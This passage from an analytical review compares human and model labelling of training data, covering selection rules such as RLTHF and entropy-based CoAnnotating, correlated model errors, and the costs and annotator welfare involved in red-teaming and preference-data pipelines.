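| All human, altered by the researchers | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF did better than training on the full set of altered human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute this to cleaner data, which is plausible because a single reward model labels more consistently than a crowd. But the lead is only 2.1 to 2.4 points. With 4,000 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points from chance alone, and a second training run might also give a different result.

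Reversing labels automatically is riskier than the RLTHF results suggest. Yeh and Li tested a similar signal on four preference datasets, with no people involved. They treated the pairs with the smallest reward differences as mislabelled and either removed them or reversed their labels. Removal slightly improved the trained model's average score on three datasets, while reversal lowered it on three. Many of the pairs that automatic methods flag have vague prompts, which a new label can't fix. RLTHF reverses only the most extreme cases, so its error rate may be lower, but removing those pairs instead would be worth testing.

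Newer models still need human help to label close comparisons. *VA-Judger* (2026), a study of video clips with sound, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on only 60% of 200 pairs of similar quality, so human annotators labelled all 9,146 such pairs in the dataset. Having people label every close pair is a simpler selection rule than RLTHF's, and it is affordable when the difficult pairs are easy to identify in advance.

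### Choosing by uncertainty

RLTHF has to train a reward model before it can rank anything. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CoAnnotating*, instead checked whether the labeller changed its answer when they reworded the question. They had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, label each text seven times with a different kind of prompt. One was a plain instruction, another was multiple choice, and a third suggested an answer and asked whether ChatGPT agreed. They measured the disagreement with entropy:

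entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of the seven answers that give a particular label, and the sum covers every label given. Seven identical answers have an entropy of 0, a split of six to one has 0.41, and a split of four to three has 0.68. ChatGPT's majority answer becomes the label for the texts with the lowest entropy, and people label the rest.

The researchers tried this on six classification tasks, with up to about 1,000 training texts each. The table shows the average F1 scores across categories for a classifier trained on the resulting labels. In the last three columns, ChatGPT labelled 40% of the texts and people labelled 60%.

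| Task | All human | Random choice | ChatGPT's stated confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 88.2 | 85.8 | 84.9 | 88.2 |
| Types of question | 92.1 | 86.1 | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| Views on abortion | 60.2 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 55.1 |
| Changes in word meaning | 57.5 | 53.2 | 55.9 | 56.9 |
| Paraphrases | 83.4 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| Conversations that turn hostile | 71.3 | 54.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

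Choosing by entropy beat random choice by 1.3 to 9.7 points on every task, but matched full human labelling only on news topics. On the tasks about views on abortion and conversations that turn hostile, giving ChatGPT any of the labelling lowered the score.

Asking ChatGPT for its confidence worked less well. It gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for 94.3% of the news texts, which hardly separates good labels from bad ones. On paraphrases, labels with higher stated confidence matched people's labels less often. Repeating the same prompt seven times was also a weak guide to label quality, because ChatGPT usually gave the same answer.

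Consistency can be a misleading sign of accuracy in newer models too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, models were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Exam questions are harder than most labelling, but the cases where a developer most needs a warning are also harder than most.

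### Choosing by the expected benefit

An uncertain label is not always worth a person's time. If people would also disagree over two nearly equal answers, paying one of them to choose teaches the target model very little. *ACT as Human* makes the related point that more accurate labels do not necessarily produce a much better model.

Hybrid Preferences, a method that Miranda and colleagues published in 2025, tries to find the mix of human and model labels that would train the best reward model, whereas RLTHF and CoAnnotating try to identify labels that are probably wrong. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), the method compares many ways of dividing the pairs between people and a model, predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on each resulting set of labels, and picks the division with the best prediction.

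In principle, predicting how much human labels would improve the trained model is better than predicting which labels are wrong, since a developer cares about the model and not the labels themselves. This approach could also send people a group of pairs that the labeller gets wrong with complete confidence, provided that the predictions reflect how much human labels help with such pairs. However, the predictions have to be learned from pairs that both people and a model have labelled, so the savings start only after the developer has paid for those labels.

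Miranda and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on their own and by having them pick the best of several answers. They did not test whether the advantage carries over to a chat model trained on the mixed labels, but RLTHF did. The results here don't compare the two methods on the same data, so they don't show which makes better use of a fixed number of human labels.

### Errors that the selection rule hides

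The main objection to all these methods is that people never see errors that the labeller makes confidently and the selector accepts. RLTHF is particularly vulnerable to this because its selector, a reward model, learns from the labeller. It is good at finding labels that break a pattern, but it can miss errors that follow one. If GPT-4o always preferred the longer summary, the reward model would learn that longer is better. The resulting mistakes would have large positive reward differences, like pair A in the example, and would go straight into the next round's training data.

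Many review procedures have the same gap by design. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects datasets of sentences translated into logic, leaves the labels that a judge model approves until last, for people to check only if they have time. This order makes sense because those labels were the most accurate in its tests, but the errors among them are the most likely to go uncorrected.

Such errors can be common. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people checked preference labels for corrected sentences. Where they reached a consensus, it matched the model label in 77.4% of cases when the model judgements were unanimous (about 24 of 31 pairs) and 57.9% when they were split. Unanimity was therefore useful evidence, but roughly one unanimous label in four was still wrong. The hate speech classifiers discussed earlier also made some errors with high confidence.

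### Using a different model as the selector

One option is to use a selector that makes different mistakes. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a study of historical documents, people review the cases on which independent models disagree. They see two conflicting answers instead of one suggestion, which should also reduce anchoring.

How much this helps depends on how independent the models' errors really are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

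shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the labeller accepts 10% of false claims and the selector accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same 0.5% of false claims, so the selector misses one in twenty of the labeller's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.28, the overlap rises to about 2.3%, and the selector misses nearly one in four of those mistakes.

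Gorbett and colleagues measured the average correlation of 0.28 between pairs of 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Checking where two models disagreed caught only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed the share of false claims that both models got wrong. That share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

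Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem in multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a developer can't assume that the problem will disappear as labellers improve.

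Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank the claims that both models accepted. Of the 10% it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were shared errors, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. But the detector needed correct labels for training and was much less accurate on unfamiliar datasets. More accurate classifiers, which read the same two models' internal activity but were trained only to recognise true claims, were better at finding the shared errors. This suggests prioritising a selector's accuracy over which company made it.

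### Using human labels to find errors

Researchers can also use human labels to choose which other examples to relabel. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), people carefully labelled a set of preference pairs with the help of search engines and language models. The researchers then tested their reward model against those labels. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from a large unchecked collection. For each pair it got right, they retrieved fewer the more confident it was, such as four if it gave the correct answer a probability of 60% and one if it gave 90%. Several language models then relabelled the retrieved pairs, guided by similar human-labelled examples.

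Confident errors count against the reward model here because its answers are compared with a person's, not the labeller's. The search can therefore find mistakes that RLTHF would leave uncorrected, as long as the human-labelled set contains something similar. After eight rounds, however, the researchers scaled up to tens of millions of pairs without further human labels and kept only those on which the reward model was sufficiently confident. Any remaining confident errors could pass this filter, although the resulting reward models beat earlier open ones on seven benchmarks.

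Checking a random sample of labels doesn't depend on guessing where the errors are. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a sample to decide how much of the labelling to leave to a model. People label a random sample of examples, including ones on which the model is confident. The software estimates the error rate for each possible uncertainty threshold, adds a margin for chance, and picks the cheapest threshold that keeps the total below a chosen limit. With a limit of 5%, the average error was between 3.3% and 4.5% on five benchmarks. CoAnnotating exceeded the limit in the paper's tests.

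HyPAC's reported savings of 46% to 86% leave out the cost of the human labels in the random sample, and they assume that human work costs as much as the longest answer the model could generate. More importantly for repairing failure modes, a limit on the overall error rate doesn't control where the errors occur. If 3% of a dataset concerns one medical condition and every label in that group is wrong, the dataset can still meet a 5% limit.

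RLTHF has people check a small sample of its trusted labels, fewer than 0.1% of the pairs. On HH-RLHF that is at most about 160 pairs, which is enough to notice if GPT-4o has misunderstood the task. But a type of error that affects 1% of the trusted labels would appear in only one or two of those pairs, where it would look like an ordinary mistake.

Passing a small random check is weak evidence that labels are correct. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed 40 low-confidence labels and 24 chosen at random from the rest. They confirmed 35 of the low-confidence labels and all 24 of the others. But even if nearly 12% of the remaining labels were wrong, a random sample of 24 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. A developer who already has named failure modes can learn more from the same effort by sampling each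 one separately. If 10% of the labels for one failure mode are wrong, 29 random checks within it have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

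## What each division of labour costs

RLTHF needed human labels for only 6 to 7% of the pairs, but a developer can't tell from that share what the work will cost. The fourth premise in the case for a hybrid pipeline is about total cost, and it holds if using a model saves more than the developer spends on setting up the search and checking its results.

total cost = set-up + generation + human checking + human writing + retraining

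Set-up is the work before the first test, such as writing prompts, building a scorer and instructing annotators. Generation covers every use of a model, including the target model's replies and the automatic scoring. People check suspected failures and drafts of training examples, and may also write examples. Retraining includes the retest that follows. Set-up costs about the same for ten failures as for ten thousand, while the costs of generation, checking and writing grow with the amount of data.

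### The price of one confirmed failure

Suppose a test input costs $0.001 to generate, answer and score, and the scorer flags 3.7% of the replies, as in the zero-shot search by Perez and colleagues. Suppose also that half of the flags are real failures and that checking each flag costs $0.50 of a person's time.

The developer needs about 27 inputs to get one flag, which costs 2.7 cents. Only half the flags are real, so each confirmed failure takes two flags on average. Those cost 5.4 cents to generate and $1.00 to check. A confirmed failure therefore costs about $1.05, and 95% of that is checking. In general:

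cost per confirmed failure = t / (f × p) + k / p

Here t is the cost of a test input, f the share of inputs flagged, p the share of flags that are real, and k the cost of a check. In the earlier break-even formula, the first term is g and the second is c. The table varies f and p and keeps t and k fixed.

| Inputs flagged | Flags that are real | Generation | Checking | Total per confirmed failure |
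|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42.3% | 50% | under $0.01 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 3.7% | 90% | $0.03 | $0.56 | $0.59 |
| 3.7% | 50% | $0.05 | $1.00 | $1.05 |
| 3.7% | 25% | $0.11 | $2.00 | $2.11 |
| 3.7% | 5% | $0.54 | $10.00 | $10.54 |
| 0.1% | 50% | $2.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| 0.01% | 50% | $20.00 | $1.00 | $21.00 |

A more aggressive generator that raises the flag rate from 3.7% to 42.3% saves only 5 cents, whereas a scorer that is right 90% of the time instead of 50% saves 47 cents. Spending on a better scorer, or on a second judge model to screen the flags, is therefore likely to pay for itself, provided the judge doesn't also discard real failures.

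Generation becomes the larger cost only when the scorer flags fewer than one input in 500, or when each test is expensive. A long conversation between an automated auditor and the target model costs far more than a tenth of a cent. At $1 per conversation, with the other figures unchanged, generation would cost $54 per confirmed failure. Paying a reviewer to read a long transcript would also cost more than $0.50.

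Ganguli and colleagues paid their crowd workers at least $60,000 for 38,961 attacks, or about $1.54 each. The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, so each success cost about $4.40. But these successes were unconfirmed. When three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.49 when ratings were reduced to success or failure. Some targets are also much harder to fool. In the question-writing experiment by Bartolo and colleagues, an unaided worker took about 81 minutes to produce one valid model-fooling question, which would cost $27 at $20 an hour.

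If finding a failure costs $4.40 with a person and $1.05 with the hybrid, a $10,000 set-up cost for the hybrid breaks even after about 3,000 failures. If the person costs $27 per failure, it breaks even after about 385.

### Counting repairs instead of examples

A low price per failure is of little use if the failures are all alike. At the prices above, the generator that kept producing questions about being invisible would yield confirmed failures for only $1.00 each. Human workers can repeat themselves too. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, and some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another. These attacks took little effort, and many tested the same weakness.

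What the developer wants to buy is a repair, so the figure to compare is the cost per repaired failure mode:

cost per repaired failure mode = total cost / number of failure modes repaired

A failure mode counts as repaired if the error rate on new inputs falls below a level set in advance and the model's other abilities don't get noticeably worse.

The next table applies this to a hypothetical project that tries to fix ten failure modes. Each failure mode needs 40 confirmed failures to describe it and 150 new training examples. A generated example costs $0.01, half of the generated drafts are usable, and a check costs $0.50. A person takes six minutes to write an example, which costs $2 at $20 an hour.

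| Cost | Models only | Model writes, people check | People write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Finding failures | $20 | $420 | $420 |
| 1,500 training examples | $15 | $1,530 | $3,000 |
| Retraining and retesting | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $1,535 | $3,950 | $5,420 |

A human-written example costs 200 times as much as an unchecked generated one, but a whole project using human-written examples costs only 3.5 times as much, because every approach includes the cost of set-up and retraining. Which approach is cheapest per repair depends on how many of the ten failure modes it repairs. If the pipeline with human checking repairs eight, each repair costs $494. The pipeline without people is cheaper if it repairs four, at $384 each, but not if it repairs three, at $512 each. Paying people to write the examples would cost $602 per repair even if nine repairs succeeded.

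Adding people lowers the cost per successful repair only if it raises the number of successful repairs by a larger factor than it raises the total cost. None of the experiments discussed so far reports the cost per repaired failure mode. Lippmann and colleagues come closest. Their crowd workers cost 23 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo and achieved about the same average reduction in errors.

The measure also gives every failure mode equal weight. A developer might reasonably spend $5,000 on a fault that produces dangerous medical advice and nothing on one that produces clumsy poems.

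### Spending the same money on people or models

In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of human and generated data at equal cost. Earlier studies had mostly compared equal numbers of examples, which hides the difference in price. Banerjee's team fixed a budget, spent it on either human or generated preference pairs, and trained a model on them.

The budgets were $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000, and human data also had a $13,000 budget. The two tasks were giving helpful replies and summarizing Reddit posts. The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, first on the preferred answers and then on the pairs. They ran everything twice with different random choices.

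The researchers took their human data from four existing datasets, three for helpfulness and one for summarization, instead of hiring annotators. They estimated the price at $1.30 per pair by dividing the $60,000 that Ganguli's team had spent by the number of attacks.

A model produced the generated pairs in three steps:

1. A version of Llama with 8 billion parameters took on a randomly chosen persona and wrote the start of a conversation or a Reddit-style post.
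2. The same model wrote two different replies or summaries.
3. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, compared the two answers 32 times in random order, and the majority decided which was better.

This cost $0.0102 per pair for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization. As in the worked example, almost all of the money was spent on checking, even though a model did it. The 32 comparisons made up about 99% of the cost for both tasks. With a single comparison, a helpfulness pair would have cost about $0.0005.

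For $100, a developer could get about 9,800 generated helpfulness pairs or 76 human ones. The researchers tested each trained model on 2,048 prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which another model, gpt-oss-20b, judged the trained model's answer better than the one people had preferred in the original dataset.

Generated data matched or beat human data at every budget where the researchers tested both. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars of spending, and more data after that helped little or did harm. On helpfulness, Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level, while the share of its replies that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

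Models trained on human-written data improved more slowly but kept improving. At $13,000, human data surpassed the best helpfulness result from generated data for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarization, it never matched generated data for any of the three models.

A small amount of human data could even make a model worse. Qwen already summarized fairly well before the experiment, and the table shows how its performance changed as the researchers added human summarization pairs.

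| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The first $7,800 of data only returned Qwen to its starting performance. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset disrupts an ability the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. Trying to repair a failure mode with a few hundred examples could therefore make it worse, which is another reason to mix them with ordinary training data.

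### How far to trust the $1.30

The estimate of $1.30 could be too high or too low. Ganguli's workers compared two replies at every turn of a conversation, so one attack could yield several preference pairs, and the price per pair may have been well below $1.30. But the conversations in HelpSteer3, the best of the human helpfulness datasets, are about six times as long as those in Anthropic's dataset, so comparing two replies properly would take longer and could cost more.

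Banerjee and colleagues tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per pair and found the same pattern. Even a larger error in the price probably wouldn't change that pattern at low budgets. At a third of the price, $1,000 would buy about 2,300 human summarization pairs, and Qwen was still below its starting point with 3,000.

The budgets also leave out the cost of training. The experiments took about 9,650 GPU hours in total. At an assumed $0.50 an hour, that would be about $4,800, more than the $3,200 spent creating both generated datasets. Leaving out this cost favours generated data, because $1,000 buys about 98,000 generated helpfulness pairs but only 769 human ones, and training on the larger set takes far longer.

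A more basic difficulty is that "human data" covers very different kinds of material. One of the helpfulness datasets infers people's preferences from votes on Reddit comments. Training on it made models worse, and cleaning the data didn't help. Models trained on HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines, improved steadily as the budget grew. A developer who commissions data for a known failure mode can write such guidelines, so the HelpSteer3 results are more relevant.

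The win rates also depend on the judgement of a model, gpt-oss-20b. Two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons per task, and the model agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but the sample was small, and the two researchers agreed on only 60% of the summary comparisons.

### Why mixing the two did badly

The researchers also spent $13,000 on mixtures of human and generated data. Nearly all the mixtures did worse than the better source alone, and some did worse than either source alone. With Llama on summarization, for example, every mixture had a win rate between 52% and 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best generated dataset. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that developers are better off using a single source.

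This result is weak evidence against hybrid pipelines, because the mixtures tested did not resemble one. No one had looked for the trained model's failures, and the human pairs did not target anything in particular. The amounts were also unusual. Because generated data is so cheap, the researchers spent only 1% to 5% of the budget on it, which bought about 12,700 to 63,700 generated helpfulness pairs. The other 95% to 99% bought 9,500 to 9,900 human pairs.

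Ashok and May tested something much closer to a hybrid and found that 125 human examples greatly improved a generated dataset of 5,000. At the helpfulness prices above, their mixture would have cost about $210. No mixture in the equal-budget experiment was close to theirs in size. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and training methods were different.

Generated data might also have helped more with a better generator. The one in this experiment had 8 billion parameters and was far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Its data stopped helping after a few hundred dollars of spending, so the researchers think the limit was quality rather than money. A stronger generator could raise that limit, making human data compare less favourably, but it could also cost more per pair, which would have the opposite effect.

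A developer with $1,000 should spend perhaps $300 on generated data and then consider other uses for the rest, such as a few hundred human examples aimed at whatever the model still gets wrong. Banerjee and colleagues list the use of small amounts of targeted human data as a question for future work.

### Earlier price estimates

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) had already reported a gap of this size. The team had a model write 64,000 instructions with answers, starting from 15 human examples. They estimated the cost at $0.02 per example, or $0.01 after a model had reworded the instructions to enlarge the dataset. For human examples, they used the Dynabench team's estimate of $0.50 to $1.00, which leaves out indirect costs such as designing the task.

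Zeng (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Code-Mixed Data Augmentation in Sentiment Analysis*, compared prices for social media posts that switch between two languages in one sentence. GPT-4 wrote 50,000 labelled Spanish-English posts for $37.92. Having three crowd workers label each of about 9,000 real posts would have cost about $1,495.

| Estimate | Human example | Generated example | Ratio |
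|---|---|---|---|
| Honovich and colleagues | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.01 to $0.02 | 25 to 100 |
| Zeng | $0.16 | $0.0008 | about 210 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | $1.30 | $0.0102 | about 130 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summarization | $1.30 | $0.0194 | 67 |

The estimates cover different jobs, from labelling a short post to attacking a chatbot, so they don't show a trend. The price of a generated example also depends heavily on how much quality control the developer adds, such as the 32 comparisons per pair.

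Human checking can cancel most of the savings from generating examples automatically. Honovich and colleagues examined 200 of their generated examples and found that only 56.5% were correct. If a person checked each example for $0.50 and discarded the bad ones, a correct example would cost about $0.92, which is close to the price of having a person write one.

The rest of the generated examples were not checked, but they still worked as training data. A model trained on the generated data scored 51.9 on the human dataset's own test, compared with 54.0 for a model trained on the same number of human examples. On a test of basic language skills, it scored higher, 42.0 to 34.6. When spending was equal, the model trained on generated data scored higher on both tests. Checking every example would therefore have been wasted effort for teaching a model to follow instructions in general. A targeted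 dataset can tolerate fewer errors, because a mistake repeated across 150 examples of one kind can teach the target model the wrong rule.

Zeng's results show that the price per example can be a poor guide to how much the data helps. A classifier trained on 3,000 real Spanish-English posts had an F1 score of 54.7%. Adding generated posts raised it to 59.8%, while adding 9,000 more human-labelled posts raised it to 58.8%, so the generated posts did slightly better for a fortieth of the money. But in Malayalam-English, where the classifier already scored 84.3%, adding generated posts lowered its score to 76.3%. These posts sounded natural to a native speaker, but they were mostly English, whereas the real ones were mostly Malayalam.

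The study also gives some indication of set-up costs. The final Spanish-English posts cost $37.92, but the total for both languages, including preliminary experiments, was $376.54. Most of that was probably spent on finding a prompt that worked, and the total doesn't include the researcher's own time.

In larger projects, staff time can cost more than everything else. Ganguli and colleagues write that engineering, training and running the models made their dataset cost at least ten times what they paid the crowd workers. That puts the total at $600,000 or more, or about $15 per attack. Replacing the crowd workers with a free generator would have saved at most a tenth of that.

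### What experts charge

Most of these estimates assume crowd workers, but the annotators who are hardest to replace now earn much more. In 2022, Ganguli's team paid the reviewers of harmful conversations at least $20 an hour. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that by January 2026, Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, put its average pay at $86 an hour. Mercor's listings ranged from $10 for bilingual speakers to $150 for finance experts.

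AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which collects advertised rates from many such companies, gives a median of $90 an hour for red teaming jobs open to US residents in early December 2026. Rates for the same kind of work vary widely. The median for work in law, medicine and finance was $24 on one platform and $300 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and $120 for software engineers. These are advertised rates, and the average worker may receive less.

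The developer pays more than the worker receives. Sacra, a research firm for investors, estimates that contractors receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor's customers spend. At that share, an expert who earns $86 an hour would cost the customer between $123 and $143 an hour.

The assumed $0.50 per check pays for 90 seconds of work at $20 an hour, 20 seconds at $90 and less than 5 seconds at $400. The next table keeps the check at 90 seconds and the writing time at six minutes, and leaves out the intermediary's share.

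| Hourly pay | One check | One confirmed failure | 150 written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.50 | $1.05 | $300 |
| $90 | $2.25 | $4.55 | $1,350 |
| $400 | $10.00 | $20.05 | $6,000 |

At these prices, the cost depends heavily on which task the expert does. Suppose a lawyer at $400 an hour spends three hours writing principles and model answers for one failure mode. A language model writes 150 examples from them, and the lawyer spends another hour checking 30 at random. The bill is about $1,600 instead of $6,000. Evidence from *RubricBench* and *FinAutoRubric* suggests that much of an expert's value comes from setting the standard, so quality may suffer little. But if the check turns up several bad examples, the lawyer has to revise the principles, and the cost rises quickly.

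Experts' time can be a limit as well as money. A specialist in a rare disease or a minor language may have only a few hours a month to give, whatever the pay, and a pipeline that sends them hundreds of false flags wastes those hours.

### Costs that fall on annotators

The price of a check also leaves out how the work affects the person doing it. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) lists several effects. Reading harmful material can cause distress, and writing one hostile prompt after another is tiring. People from marginalized groups may carry an extra burden if their employer expects them to draw on their own experience of abuse. The paper argues from the history of content moderation and presents no new measurements.

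Automation is often meant to spare people this work, and it does reduce the hours, but it can make the remaining hours worse. People who write attacks can choose the subject and stop when it becomes unpleasant, while people who review flagged replies see whatever the search has found. In the worked example, half of those replies would be genuinely harmful. Zhang and colleagues describe how social media companies automated moderation to cut costs, pressed the remaining moderators to work faster without more support, and then faced high turnover and lawsuits. Turnover also adds directly to the developer's costs, because every new annotator needs training.

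There is some evidence that good conditions help. Ganguli and colleagues paid their reviewers by the hour rather than per conversation, let them preview and skip material, and stayed in daily contact with them. On a scale from 0 to 4, the reviewers' average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset and 0.24 for feeling afraid. However, the survey was optional, and its 49 responses came from only 15 people, so anyone who disliked the work may have left. Conditions elsewhere can be much worse. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers, the Communications Workers of America union complains of low wages, unpaid training time and a lack of mental health protection.

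Loss of skill is harder to price. Zhang and colleagues say that moderators who work in one area, such as terrorism, gradually learn to recognise cases a newcomer would miss. They warn that relying too heavily on automation can leave testers with less control over their work. Testers may also lose skill, since someone who only approves a model's suggestions gets little practice in making such judgements. The students who submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged were perhaps an early sign of this, though a 12-minute session can't show a decline in skill. If reviewers become worse at spotting false flags or new kinds of failure, their checks will be less useful but cost the same, and the accounts won't show the difference.

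The same paper suggests using automation to build skill, for example by introducing new testers to disturbing material in stages or having a model write variations on an expert's prompts. A developer could also reserve one paid hour in ten for testing without a model's help. In the worked example, this would add about 11 cents to the cost of each confirmed failure, and testers might find failures that the generator never produces.
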